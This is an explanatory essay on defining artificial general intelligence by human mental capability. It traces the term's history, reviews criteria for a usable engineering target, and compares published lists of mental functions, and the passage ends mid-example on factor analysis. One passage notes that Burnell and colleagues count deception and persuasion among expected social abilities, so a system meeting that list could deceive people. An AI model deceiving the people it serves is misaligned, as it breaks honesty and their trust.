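# Human-level mental capability as a definition of AGI, and the functions it leaves unspecified

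## What the definition says and what a target has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the mental capabilities of a human being. Researchers adopted the name in the early 2000s to distinguish such a machine from programs that do one thing, like playing chess. The term has since spread from a small research community to company charters and government strategies. In September 2026 the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

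The usual definition is appealing because everyone knows something about human minds, but it is much less helpful as an instruction to an engineer.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could start arms races too fast for anyone to control. He defined advanced AGI as machines that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and replace a person in practically any industrial or military operation. Gubrud used the brain only as a standard of comparison, adding that the machines need not copy it, be conscious, or have any competence their work did not require.

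The name reached AI researchers by another route. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg (2026), dates the coinage to 2001. The editors rejected "strong AI", partly because it implies that existing programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, are "weak", and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines really have minds. One advantage of "general" was its link to the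 "g factor" in psychology, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still found the word problematic because no real system is good at every kind of problem.

As Burnell and colleagues quote it, that book defined AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied, complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Oddly, the definition does not mention the human mind. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a later volume likewise described a general-purpose capability not restricted to a narrow set of problems. These people wanted breadth. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *Scientific American*, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that they felt colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines while training computers to master single games. Joanna Bryson,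 who was working in AI at the time, heard the new term as a pejorative aimed at everyone else in the field.

Humans are the usual example of breadth, and several of the best-known definitions of AGI now use them as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects a number of these definitions. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Both definitions cover only cognitive ability. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

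### A level and an example

An airline that wants a new aircraft might ask for a range of 6,000 kilometres with a payload of 20 tonnes. Those figures leave the choice of wings and engines to the designer, but they are enough to start work from. A known equation relates range to cruising speed, the ratio of lift to drag, the engines' fuel consumption and the share of take-off weight that is fuel, and engineers can measure and improve each of these. When the aircraft is ready, a test flight shows whether it meets the order.

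Now suppose the airline asks for an aircraft as good as a bird. A godwit can cross the Pacific without landing, a hummingbird can hover, and both can raise chicks. The request gives a level of ability and some examples, but the designer still doesn't know what to build. Pei Wang uses much the same comparison in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Wang notes that "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both possible engineering goals, but different ones, and that anyone who takes the first to mean the second will reject good designs for being unlike a bird.

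"As capable as a human mind" is a request of the second sort. A builder given this request would want to know which mental functions the machine needs. A mental function is something a mind does, such as remembering a name or planning a route, described without specifying what carries it out. Psychologists group functions into broad categories called faculties. Burnell and colleagues, for instance, list memory as a faculty and define it as the ability to store and retrieve information over time. This definition covers both recalling last Tuesday's lunch and knowing what the word "lunch" means.

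A faculty may or may not correspond to a single part of a mind. A module is a distinct part that carries out one function or a few, largely on its own. A computer's hard disk is a module for storage, but a neural network trained on text has no such part and stores what it has learned across the same numbers it uses for everything else. An architecture is the arrangement of the parts and the rules by which they exchange information and control. Two machines could have the same functions and quite different architectures. In the notes for Temple University's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, Wang gives the "identification, specification, and coordination of the functions" as the difficulty in building general AI by integrating many of them. Using humans as the standard doesn't resolve that difficulty, since nobody has a complete list of the human mind's parts.

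A loose definition of intelligence may matter little to a whole field, but it can cause problems for a single project. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, observes that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. Wang partly agrees, noting that physics and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, but separates a dictionary definition, which summarises how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets out what a particular project is trying to make. If a project's members base some design decisions on one idea of intelligence and some on another, the project may have a fault that engineering can't fix.

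The history of computer chess illustrates the risk of choosing the wrong target. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. They also cautioned, in a passage Muehlhauser also quotes, that there might be a trick that was to human thinking as the wheel is to the leg, supremely effective but no help in understanding people. Engineers found something like that trick, and chess machines passed the best human players in the 1990s without leading to general intelligence.

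Muehlhauser's own thought experiment shows a related difficulty. He imagines a company combining the best narrow programs available into one "Kludge AI". It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, which also fairly describes nearly any person. Muehlhauser nevertheless refused to call it general, because it might not be able to transfer what it learned in one domain to another. He may well be right, but he had to go beyond "human-level" and require a particular function, the transfer of learning, before the machine clearly failed.

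### Two jobs and three tests

A target is a statement of what to build that is precise enough both to guide a builder and to let a judge decide whether the builder has succeeded. A statement can serve one of these purposes and be useless for the other. For example, Goertzel once proposed a "robot college student test", which a machine would pass by enrolling at a human university, taking classes as people do and earning a degree. The criterion is very clear for a judge, but a builder would learn almost nothing from it about where to begin.

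Wang borrows four requirements for a working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who drew them up for the concept of probability. The definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. Exactness mostly helps people judge whether a machine meets the definition, while fruitfulness helps those building one by separating the features of human intelligence it has to reproduce from those it can omit. Defining AGI by the human mind does well on closeness to usage and simplicity but badly on exactness. Wang's general objection to such definitions is that anyone who defines intelligence through words like "mind" or "thinking" must first define those words, which is no easier.

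In a more recent and more combative paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose three tests for a definition of AGI. It must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. A definition is feasible if its goal is achievable in theory. To be consistent, a definition that claims generality must be general in some meaningful way. An assessable definition leads to clear subgoals and strategies and comes with a clear metric of progress.

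Feasibility rules out definitions that cover every computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every problem. They add that anyone who spreads finite resources over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. The human-mind definition is feasible because human minds exist, so whatever they do must be possible.

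Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general at all, so they judge that Hassabis's and Hendrycks's definitions both fail on consistency. Magnus Carlsen, whom they describe as widely considered the greatest chess player of all time, plays badly compared with an ordinary modern chess program, and people cannot echolocate as bats do. Hassabis and Elon Musk have answered that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain ever has enough of these, and that real people can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

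Goldfeder and colleagues probably have the stronger argument here, but it is not clear how much it matters for a builder. They object to the word "general". A laboratory that called its goal "human-level AI" and didn't claim generality would avoid the objection without changing anything about the machine. They foresee this reply and insist that semantics matter when a field names its final goal, since the belief that humans are general has led people to aim at mimicking humans, which they consider far too limited. That is a reason to want a different target, but it doesn't show that the human one is unusable.

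Assessability is the more serious test for the human-mind definition, but the paper hardly applies it there. Its table of failures lists one failing per definition, though the paper notes that some have several, and only OpenAI's definition by economically valuable work is listed as "not assessable". (The same definition appears in another row, misattributed, as "not consistent".) The test covers both things a target has to do, which are to give builders subgoals and evaluators a metric. "Any cognitive task that humans can do" provides neither until someone specifies which tasks, how they are grouped and whose performance counts.

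### Five ways to resemble a mind

A definition must also specify the respect in which the machine should be like a mind. Wang distinguishes five, in a scheme that goes back to a 2008 paper. The scheme describes any agent by its percepts $P$ (what comes in), its internal states $S$ and its actions $A$ (what goes out), each a sequence over time. A human is then $H = \langle P_H, S_H, A_H \rangle$ and a computer $C = \langle P_C, S_C, A_C \rangle$, and each kind of likeness is a different reading of "$C$ is similar to $H$". Memory is a convenient example for comparing the five, because a machine with human-like memory would be very different depending on which reading is meant.

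Likeness of **structure**, the aim of brain modelling, is the strictest kind. It requires all three sequences to correspond: $P_C \approx P_H$, $S_C \approx S_H$, $A_C \approx A_H$. In people, forming new memories of events depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. The machine would therefore need a part that did the same work, had similar connections to the rest, and stored traces that changed over the following days and weeks as the brain's do. This gives a builder a great deal of instruction, arguably too much. On the Temple University course page *Objective and Strategy*, Wang remarks that some biological details may be neither possible nor necessary to reproduce. Likeness of structure gives no way to tell which. Wang adds that if copying the brain were the only way to achieve intelligence, it would be more honest to drop the term AI and speak of brain emulation.

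Likeness of **behaviour** requires only that $P_C \approx P_H$ and $A_C \approx A_H$; the internal states need not match. The machine's memory may work in any way, provided it fails as ours does. After hearing thirty words once, it should recall perhaps a dozen, remember the ones at the beginning and end of the list best, and occasionally produce a word that was never on it.

The best-known case is the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, now usually called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge would immediately identify a machine that repeated back a 200-digit number after one reading, so a builder who wants to win has to make the machine's memory worse. Turing did not offer the game as a definition of thinking. As Wang points out, Turing raised the objection that machines might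 do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection very strong. He replied only that the objection would not matter if a machine played the game well, which makes success sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

Anyone who runs such a test also has to set its conditions. Muehlhauser expected the $100,000 Loebner Prize to require a program to fool half the judges during thirty minutes of unrestricted conversation, and to interpret sound and pictures as well. Changing the share of judges or the length of the conversation would change the test. When Wang surveyed the field, few AI projects aimed to make a program pretend to be human, and some researchers thought the exercise was a distraction.

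**Capability** is a still weaker requirement. At some moments $i$ and $j$, the computer and a human only have to meet similar problems, $p^C_i \approx p^H_j$, and give similar solutions, $a^C_i \approx a^H_j$. An ordinary database can tell a customer what she ordered last March better than any clerk can, so machines have had memory in this sense for decades. Few people would call the database intelligent, so this reading also has to specify which problems require intelligence. A common answer is "those that only human minds can solve", but a problem leaves that class as soon as a computer solves it.

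A definition by **function** compares the mappings that produce solutions rather than particular solutions. If the computer's action is $a^C_i = f_C(p^C_i)$ and the human's is $a^H_j = f_H(p^H_j)$, the definition requires that $f_C \approx f_H$, but the actual inputs and outputs may differ completely. Memory, for example, is the function of taking something in, keeping it, and returning it when a suitable cue arrives, so a machine that did this with readings from a sensor no human has would still have a memory. AI textbooks mostly follow this approach, with a chapter each for reasoning, learning, planning and so on.

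Wang worries that researchers who define intelligence by function will specify each function in isolation. What a person remembers, for example, depends on what she was attending to at the time and what she is trying to do now, and specifying memory as storage and retrieval leaves out those connections. Wang's own example is learning. Machine-learning researchers commonly specify it as using one algorithm to produce another, a model for some problem, but learning in people is connected to everything else they do. Functions that different groups have specified on incompatible assumptions are hard to combine, and Wang considers this obstacle more theoretical than technical.

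Under the last reading, **principle**, researchers look for one rule behind all of it. The mapping runs from an agent's whole history of percepts to its whole course of conduct, $A_C = F_C(P_C)$ and $A_H = F_H(P_H)$, with $F_C \approx F_H$. Memory would follow from the rule, so nobody would specify it separately. Wang's own candidate is that intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system short of time and storage has to forget some things and keep accessible what its experience suggests it will need. Forgetting would therefore follow from the design, whereas a builder who aims only for similar behaviour has to fake it. Sceptics call the search for principles like this "physics envy" and doubt that such a mixed set of phenomena has a neat explanation. Wang concedes that most people will stay unconvinced until someone builds a system on such a principle and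 others widely accept it as intelligent.

Wang compares the mind to a mountain in a poem by Su Shi, which looks like a range from the front and a cliff from the side. Each of the five kinds of likeness is a view of the whole mind, rather than a part of it, and each leads to a different machine. Even a perfect simulation of a brain would not necessarily behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a human body and a human past. The memory example supports Wang's view, since human-style forgetting would ruin the database, while the database's perfect recall would make a machine fail the imitation game. "The mental capabilities of a human" most naturally means capability or function, but it could mean either, so two people can agree on the phrase while having different machines in mind.

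### What a mind computes and how

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, trace part of the confusion to people using "human-level" and "human-like" interchangeably. Human-level intelligence means thinking as well as humans do, while human-like intelligence means thinking by processes comparable to theirs. Either can occur without the other. A chess engine plays chess far above human level but is hardly human-like. A program that forgot word lists in exactly the pattern humans do, but could do nothing else, would be human-like in one narrow respect and well below human level overall.

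A system's level of capability is also independent of its breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this point in George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, he says, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but, in his view, already general. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". That seems right as a fact about intelligence, but an arbitrary point can still make a good target, as the four-minute mile did, as long as everyone agrees where it is.

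The neuroscientist David Marr drew a finer distinction, between three levels of describing a system that processes information. The first, which Marr called computational, is what the system computes and why. The second is how it represents information and what procedure it follows. The third is the physical material that carries out the procedure. For memory, the first level might be returning the stored item that best fits a cue. At the second, a system could check its items one at a time, look the cue up in an index, or complete a stored pattern from a fragment of it. The third could be nerve cells or transistors. Two systems can be identical at the first level and have nothing in common at the other two.

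Researchers who define AGI by the human mind often deliberately stop at Marr's first level. Burnell and colleagues say that their list of faculties covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how, so that it favours no particular way of building one. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of an earlier Google DeepMind scheme for grading systems, told *Scientific American* that her group also looked at what an AI can do, to "acknowledge the practicality of what's happening". There is a good case for this approach, since judging a system requires knowing only what it can do, and a definition that prescribed the mechanism would exclude a machine that could do everything a person can but did it by unfamiliar means.

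Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that a definition that concerns only outward performance gives no guidance about what to build. They want AGI researchers to consult four decades of work on cognitive architectures, which are worked-out designs for a whole mind, such as Soar and ACT-R. They think the people now leading AGI development mostly ignore this work.

Their complaint is fair against a bare demand for human-level performance. It is weaker against a careful description at Marr's first level, because Marr thought that level did offer guidance. In a 1977 passage that Wang quotes, Marr describes reaching a result in AI by first isolating a particular information-processing problem and developing a theory of what the solution has to compute, and only then moving on to an algorithm. A builder who had such a theory for memory, and for each of the other things a mind does, would know what every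 part of the machine had to achieve and could achieve it without copying the brain. "Any cognitive task that humans can do" falls far short of this, since it doesn't even list the functions.

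## Listing the mental functions

The first step towards a usable target is therefore to list the functions of the human mind. Several groups have done this, some for machines and some for theories of the mind. Their lists all include knowledge, learning and reasoning, but they differ on attention, speed, touch, social understanding and much else. Most of the differences come from how and why each group made its list.

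### Ten domains from intelligence tests

To let anyone check whether an AI meets their standard of a well-educated adult, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, started from the tests that psychologists already give to people. They took most of their list of mental functions from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, followed by broad abilities such as visual processing, and then dozens of narrow ones such as finding a path through a maze by eye. Psychologists derived the hierarchy mainly by factor analysis, a statistical method that infers a few underlying abilities by finding which test scores rise and fall together across people.

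The theory combines two earlier ones. John Carroll used a century of test results to arrange mental abilities in three levels, and Raymond Cattell and John Horn developed an account of the broad abilities. According to *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, the two came together through Carroll's and Horn's consultations with the developers of the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests. The theories still differed, as the review *Giftedness* notes, because Carroll accepted a single general intelligence at the top, which Horn and Cattell rejected. Kevin McGrew, who combined the two accounts in 1997, is now one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

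Three of the ten domains concern memory: working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. Two more, visual processing and auditory processing, concern the senses. The other five are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, and reading and writing. Each domain counts for a tenth of the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues divide every domain into narrower abilities and give sample questions for them.

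On-the-spot reasoning comprises five abilities: deduction, induction, planning, adaptation and theory of mind. The questions on deduction are logic puzzles. For induction, the machine takes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test in which it has to find the rule behind a pattern. In one planning question, it has to arrange a fourteen-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. Adaptation uses a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Theory of mind means working out what other people believe or want. In one example, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the machine has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

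Testing long-term memory storage takes longer. The machine might learn the names of several cartoon aliens, go through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then have to name each alien in a new session.

Not all of this list comes from CHC theory. In their appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues match deduction and induction to particular narrow abilities in the theory, but they give no match for theory of mind, planning or adaptation. They test theory of mind and planning with benchmarks that AI researchers wrote. All three look like sensible additions, but they mean the list has less of the theory's evidence behind it than its reputation suggests.

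CHC theory is a useful starting point because nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow its design, so a judge can begin with material that psychologists have refined for decades. The drawback is that the list reflects their view of what was worth testing in people.

### Ten faculties from cognitive science

Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of evidence: laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. They arrived at eight basic faculties and two composite ones. The basic faculties are perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, generation, metacognition and executive functions. Generation means producing outputs such as speech, text, movements or commands to a computer. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and control it. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a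 goal, for example by planning or holding back a habitual response.

The two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each use several basic ones together. Problem solving involves understanding a problem, recalling whatever is relevant, breaking the problem into smaller goals, and making and carrying out a plan. Social cognition covers reading faces and tones of voice, theory of mind, and social skills such as negotiation, persuasion and deception. Burnell and colleagues say that persuasion and deception could be harmful depending on the context, but they include both among the abilities to expect of a generally intelligent system, so a system that met the full list would be able to deceive people.

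Burnell and colleagues present the list as a hypothesis. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would fail at some tasks most people can do, but say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They call the list "very much a starting point" and are sure that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit it.

A list made in this way doesn't come with tests. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they offered $200,000 in prizes for other researchers to write tests for the five faculties where existing evaluations had the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. All of these except learning have no real counterpart among Hendrycks's ten domains, so the two groups seem to know most about testing the same things.

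### Two older lists

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, made theirs through discussion. Twelve researchers, Goertzel among them, developed it around a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. It has fourteen areas:

- perception, attention, memory and learning
- reasoning, planning and quantitative skill
- actuation, which means moving, navigating and using tools
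- communication, social interaction, and modelling oneself and others
- emotion and motivation
- building and creation, which includes forming new concepts

Each area has several entries. Motivation, for example, includes deferred gratification and altruism. Sympathy and empathy appear twice, once under emotion and once under modelling oneself and others.

Such overlaps did little harm, because Adams and colleagues wanted the list as an aid to inventing tests. They worried that researchers who choose a testing environment first will think only of tasks that suit it. Going through a broad list of human abilities can help researchers notice what is missing. Adams and colleagues described their approach as intuitive and said that a precise list was beyond current science. They also declined to put the areas in order, since robotics researchers tend to begin with perception and movement, while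 those who build on logic begin with language and inference. They recommended considering a wide range of abilities and said outright that they were not advocating any particular list.

The Newell Test comes from psychology and is meant for grading theories of the mind. Allen Newell, one of the early chess researchers, complained that psychologists had become absorbed in small questions and lost sight of the whole mind. In 1980 and again in 1990 he listed what a theory of the whole mind should explain. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere reduced his lists to twelve criteria and proposed ways to grade a theory on each. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) gives the twelve as flexible behaviour, real-time performance, adaptive behaviour, a vast knowledge base, dynamic behaviour, knowledge integration, natural language, consciousness, learning, development, evolution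 and the brain.

Few of these criteria are functions, meaning things a mind does. Flexibility and adaptiveness are qualities of everything a person does. "Dynamic" here means coping with mistakes and surprises. The last three criteria concern how human minds come about and what they are made of, so they suit a theory of people better than a specification for a machine. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* drops those three when it compares the test with a general definition of intelligence. It also identifies two omissions, the social side of intelligence and any idea that something "truly matters" to the system.

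Criteria this broad are hard to apply. *Centaur* (2024) introduced a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments, and its makers describe it as the first model to satisfy most of Newell's criteria. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes this, and for most of the criteria it distinguishes Centaur, as a fixed system, from the kind of network underneath it. For example, a network can learn while its makers are training it and stop learning once they have finished.

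### Where the lists disagree

The table matches the lists function by function. If a list has no separate heading for a function, the entry gives the heading that covers it. A dash means the list has no clear place for the function.

| Function | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Adams and colleagues | Newell Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight and hearing | Visual processing; auditory processing | Perception | Perception | Implied by dynamic behaviour |
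| Touch | Left out deliberately | Mentioned under perception, without detail | Under perception | – |
| Movement | Left out, apart from moving a pointer | Under generation | Actuation | Implied by dynamic behaviour |
| Language | Reading and writing; speech under auditory processing | Divided among perception, generation and learning | Communication | Natural language |
| Attention | Under working memory and reasoning | Attention | Attention | – |
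| Working memory | Working memory | Under executive functions | Under memory | – |
| Learning and lasting memory | Long-term memory storage; long-term memory retrieval | Learning; memory | Learning; memory | Learning |
| Knowledge of the world | General knowledge | Under memory | Under memory | Vast knowledge base |
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving | Reasoning | Knowledge integration |
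| Mathematics | Mathematics | Under reasoning and problem solving | Quantitative skill | – |
| Planning | Under on-the-spot reasoning | Under executive functions | Planning | – |
| Metacognition | – | Metacognition | Self-awareness, under modelling oneself and others | Consciousness |
| Social cognition | Spread over three domains | Social cognition | Social interaction; modelling oneself and others | – |
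| Emotion and motivation | Recognising facial expressions, under visual processing | Goal setting, under executive functions | Emotion; motivation | – |
| Speed | Speed | Measured for every faculty, but not a faculty | – | Real-time performance |

Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks's score, through ten abilities worth one point each. They include reaction time, simple arithmetic, and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in twenty seconds. Processing speed is one of the broad abilities in CHC theory. It is reasonable to count it as part of a person's mind because a person can't switch to a faster brain, but an AI system can be moved to faster chips. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed depends partly on how a system thinks, but they leave it out of their faculties because it also depends on hardware and the network connection. They still want evaluators to record it for every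 faculty, since a self-driving car, for example, has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it.

Newell's criterion of real-time performance in effect makes speed a requirement for every other function, since a theory has to explain how people do everything else at the pace they do it. For an AGI target, this seems better than measuring speed separately. A machine could react instantly to a flashing light and still take six hours to book a flight, and a user would care about the slow booking.

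Attention is missing from Hendrycks's domains because it is not one of the broad abilities in CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues include it at a lower level, as a narrow ability called attentional control. They match it to a working memory question that gives the machine the list 10, 20, 30 and has it add 40 and reverse the order. Psychologists also have trouble placing attention. Treviño, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How do we measure attention?*, gave 636 people fourteen attention tests used in laboratories or clinics. The results sorted into five groups. Tracking several moving objects fell into a different group from searching a cluttered display, and sustaining attention over time was in another. Two common clinical tests, repeating strings of digits and doing arithmetic, did not belong with attention at all. Another widely used test, in which people match digits to symbols, has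 at various times been counted as a measure of attention, working memory, processing speed and executive function. Given this disagreement about the tests, two careful groups could easily put attention in different places.

The absence of metacognition has more practical consequences. Suppose someone asks a machine to describe the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned there, so a machine that invents a strategy has failed. Hendrycks and colleagues, who use this question, count the failure against long-term memory retrieval. On Burnell's list it would fit at least as well under metacognition, which includes judging how likely an answer is to be right. The classification affects whether a builder tries to improve what the machine stores or how it finds it, or instead works on getting the machine to notice when it doesn't know.

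Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over three domains. They put cognitive empathy under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under image captioning, and theory of mind under on-the-spot reasoning. Failing at all three would cost a machine at most eight points out of a hundred, even if it lost every point for common sense, visual perception and theory of mind. Hendrycks and colleagues have no entry for cooperation or negotiation, which Burnell and colleagues list as social skills. An AI system that explains other people's beliefs perfectly but can't work with anyone could therefore do very well on Hendrycks's list. This gap matters if the standard is a well-educated adult, who spends much of the working day dealing with other people.

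Movement and touch again raise the question of what counts as mental. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The distinction isn't entirely clear, as the circle-drawing test shows. Burnell and colleagues count control of a body or robot as part of generation. They mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature as useful for a machine that cooks or works in a factory, but leave out the details because they don't know how much these senses matter to intelligence. Adams and colleagues include all of these abilities, along with taste and the sense of where one's limbs are. They had in mind robots and virtual worlds, and the fact that human intelligence develops in a body with many thousands of sensors.

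CHC theory doesn't settle which bodily abilities count as mental functions, because it includes touch only provisionally. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their conception of intelligence is "not exhaustive". One example they give of what it omits is bodily skill, which the psychologist Howard Gardner counted as a form of intelligence. Threading a needle requires both physical and mental ability, and the usual definition of AGI gives no way to decide whether to include it.

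### How finely to divide a mind

A function that is a main heading in one list is often a detail in another. Mathematics, for example, is a tenth of Hendrycks's score and extends to calculus. Burnell and colleagues mention it twice, as a kind of reasoning and as a kind of problem solving. For Adams and colleagues, quantitative skill means things like counting objects in view and measuring with simple tools.

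Psychologists haven't agreed on the number of abilities either. Carroll's model had eight broad abilities and over seventy specific ones, and *Giftedness* reports that a later version of CHC theory has sixteen broad ones. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, a paper about ageing federal judges, describes a version with seventeen, three of which, including touch, are unconfirmed. The paper also says that leading experts think there may be as many as twenty. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight broad abilities and more than eighty narrow ones.

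Revisions to CHC theory can affect what a machine has to do to pass. The theory used to treat long-term retrieval as one broad ability. Researchers split it in two after finding evidence that learning new material and recalling old material were distinct. Hendrycks and colleagues have one domain for storage and another for retrieval, so together these count for a fifth of the score. Had they used the older version of the theory in the same way, the same abilities would have been one domain out of nine and counted for a ninth.

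Burnell and colleagues use only ten headings, but their appendix divides these into much narrower abilities. Perception alone has 28 for sight, hearing and text, from detecting brightness to understanding computer code. Memory includes knowledge of the world, which includes specialist knowledge, which includes medical knowledge. There is no obvious reason to stop there, since medicine divides into cardiology and dozens of other specialties, each of which divides again. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) instead evaluates AI agents on only five criteria, one of which covers memory as a whole. These five were chosen because they recur in work on both AI agents and human cognition and because each is measurable.

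A coarse list of mental functions is easier to remember and fill, but it can hide gaps within a function. A machine might know every fact in an encyclopedia but be unable to recall what its user told it yesterday, and a single score for memory would make it look average. With a very fine list, a builder might think every entry is a part that has to be constructed. People detect edges on the way to recognising a face, but a machine may be able to recognise the face without a separate edge detector.

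How a list divides mental functions matters as much as how many it includes. Much research on human memory distinguishes short-term from long-term storage. Burnell and colleagues decided against organising their memory faculty this way, because these are mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not have. They list working memory under executive functions, since it means manipulating information in pursuit of a goal and draws on attention as well as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the human division, so they need a way to tell working memory from long-term storage in a machine. They require tests of long-term storage to take place in a new session. This rule works for a chatbot whose conversations begin and end, but it is harder to apply to a machine that runs continuously, as people do.

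### Functions that people lack

A list made from human abilities also does not easily cover machines that do something no person does. The clearest example is how language models take in text. People read by seeing print or feeling braille, but a language model receives text directly. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and converts each one into numbers, so the model does not process the shapes of the letters. This helps explain why models that could summarise a legal contract have had difficulty counting the letters in a word.

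Burnell and colleagues include text perception in their list while acknowledging that it isn't strictly a human capability. Leaving it out would be strange, because text is central to modern society and to how today's systems learn. But including it raises the question of how much credit a machine should get for an ability without a human equivalent, especially as the task is in one sense easier than reading, since the machine doesn't have to pick out letters and words from an image. They set a minimum standard that an AGI should understand a given text at least as well as a person would who saw it on a page. This rule is sensible, and it follows from their decision to judge what a system accomplishes regardless of how.

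Hendrycks and colleagues test reading and writing entirely through text input and output, which treats a model's access to text as equivalent to reading. They don't discuss the difference between the two. Some of their questions fit this format awkwardly, such as which of several letters is facing the correct way, which a person would answer by looking at the letters' shapes.

Burnell and colleagues name two more abilities that AI systems have and humans don't: sensing distance with lasers and producing images directly, without drawing them. They leave both for later versions of their list. Hendrycks and colleagues already include the second, giving three points of their score for synthesising images and short videos. One of their examples is a video of somebody typing on a keyboard, which a well-educated adult could film but not generate. Their list therefore includes an ability that their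 definition of AGI does not require, and a machine that matched such an adult in every respect would fall short of a full score.

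## Checking whether the listed functions are distinct parts

An engineer could treat any of these lists as a parts list and assign memory to one team, attention to another and reasoning to a third. This makes sense if each name refers to something that works separately in a mind and could be built separately in a machine. But a name can be useful without referring to a separate part. Doctors can measure a patient's fitness and predict a good deal from it, for example, though fitness is not a distinct part of the body. Psychologists have looked for the mind's real divisions mainly in the test scores of large groups and in the brain, and some researchers now analyse the scores of AI systems in the same way.

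### What factor analysis can find

Hendrycks and colleagues describe CHC theory as the most empirically validated model of human cognition. Much of that validation consists of factor analysis, which a very small example can illustrate. Suppose six people take five tests, each marked out of 20. (All the scores are invented.)

| | Vocabulary | Comprehension | Rotating shapes | Map reading | Recognising friends' faces |
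|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 20 |
| Ben | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Cleo | 14 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Dev | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Eva | 9 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| Finn | 7 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Setting aside the faces test for now, the average score on each test is 12. Ana scores above average on all of these tests, and Finn scores below. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between vocabulary and comprehension is 0.91, as is the correlation between rotating shapes and map reading. Correlations between a word test and a spatial test are lower, at 0.39 or 0.48, but still positive.

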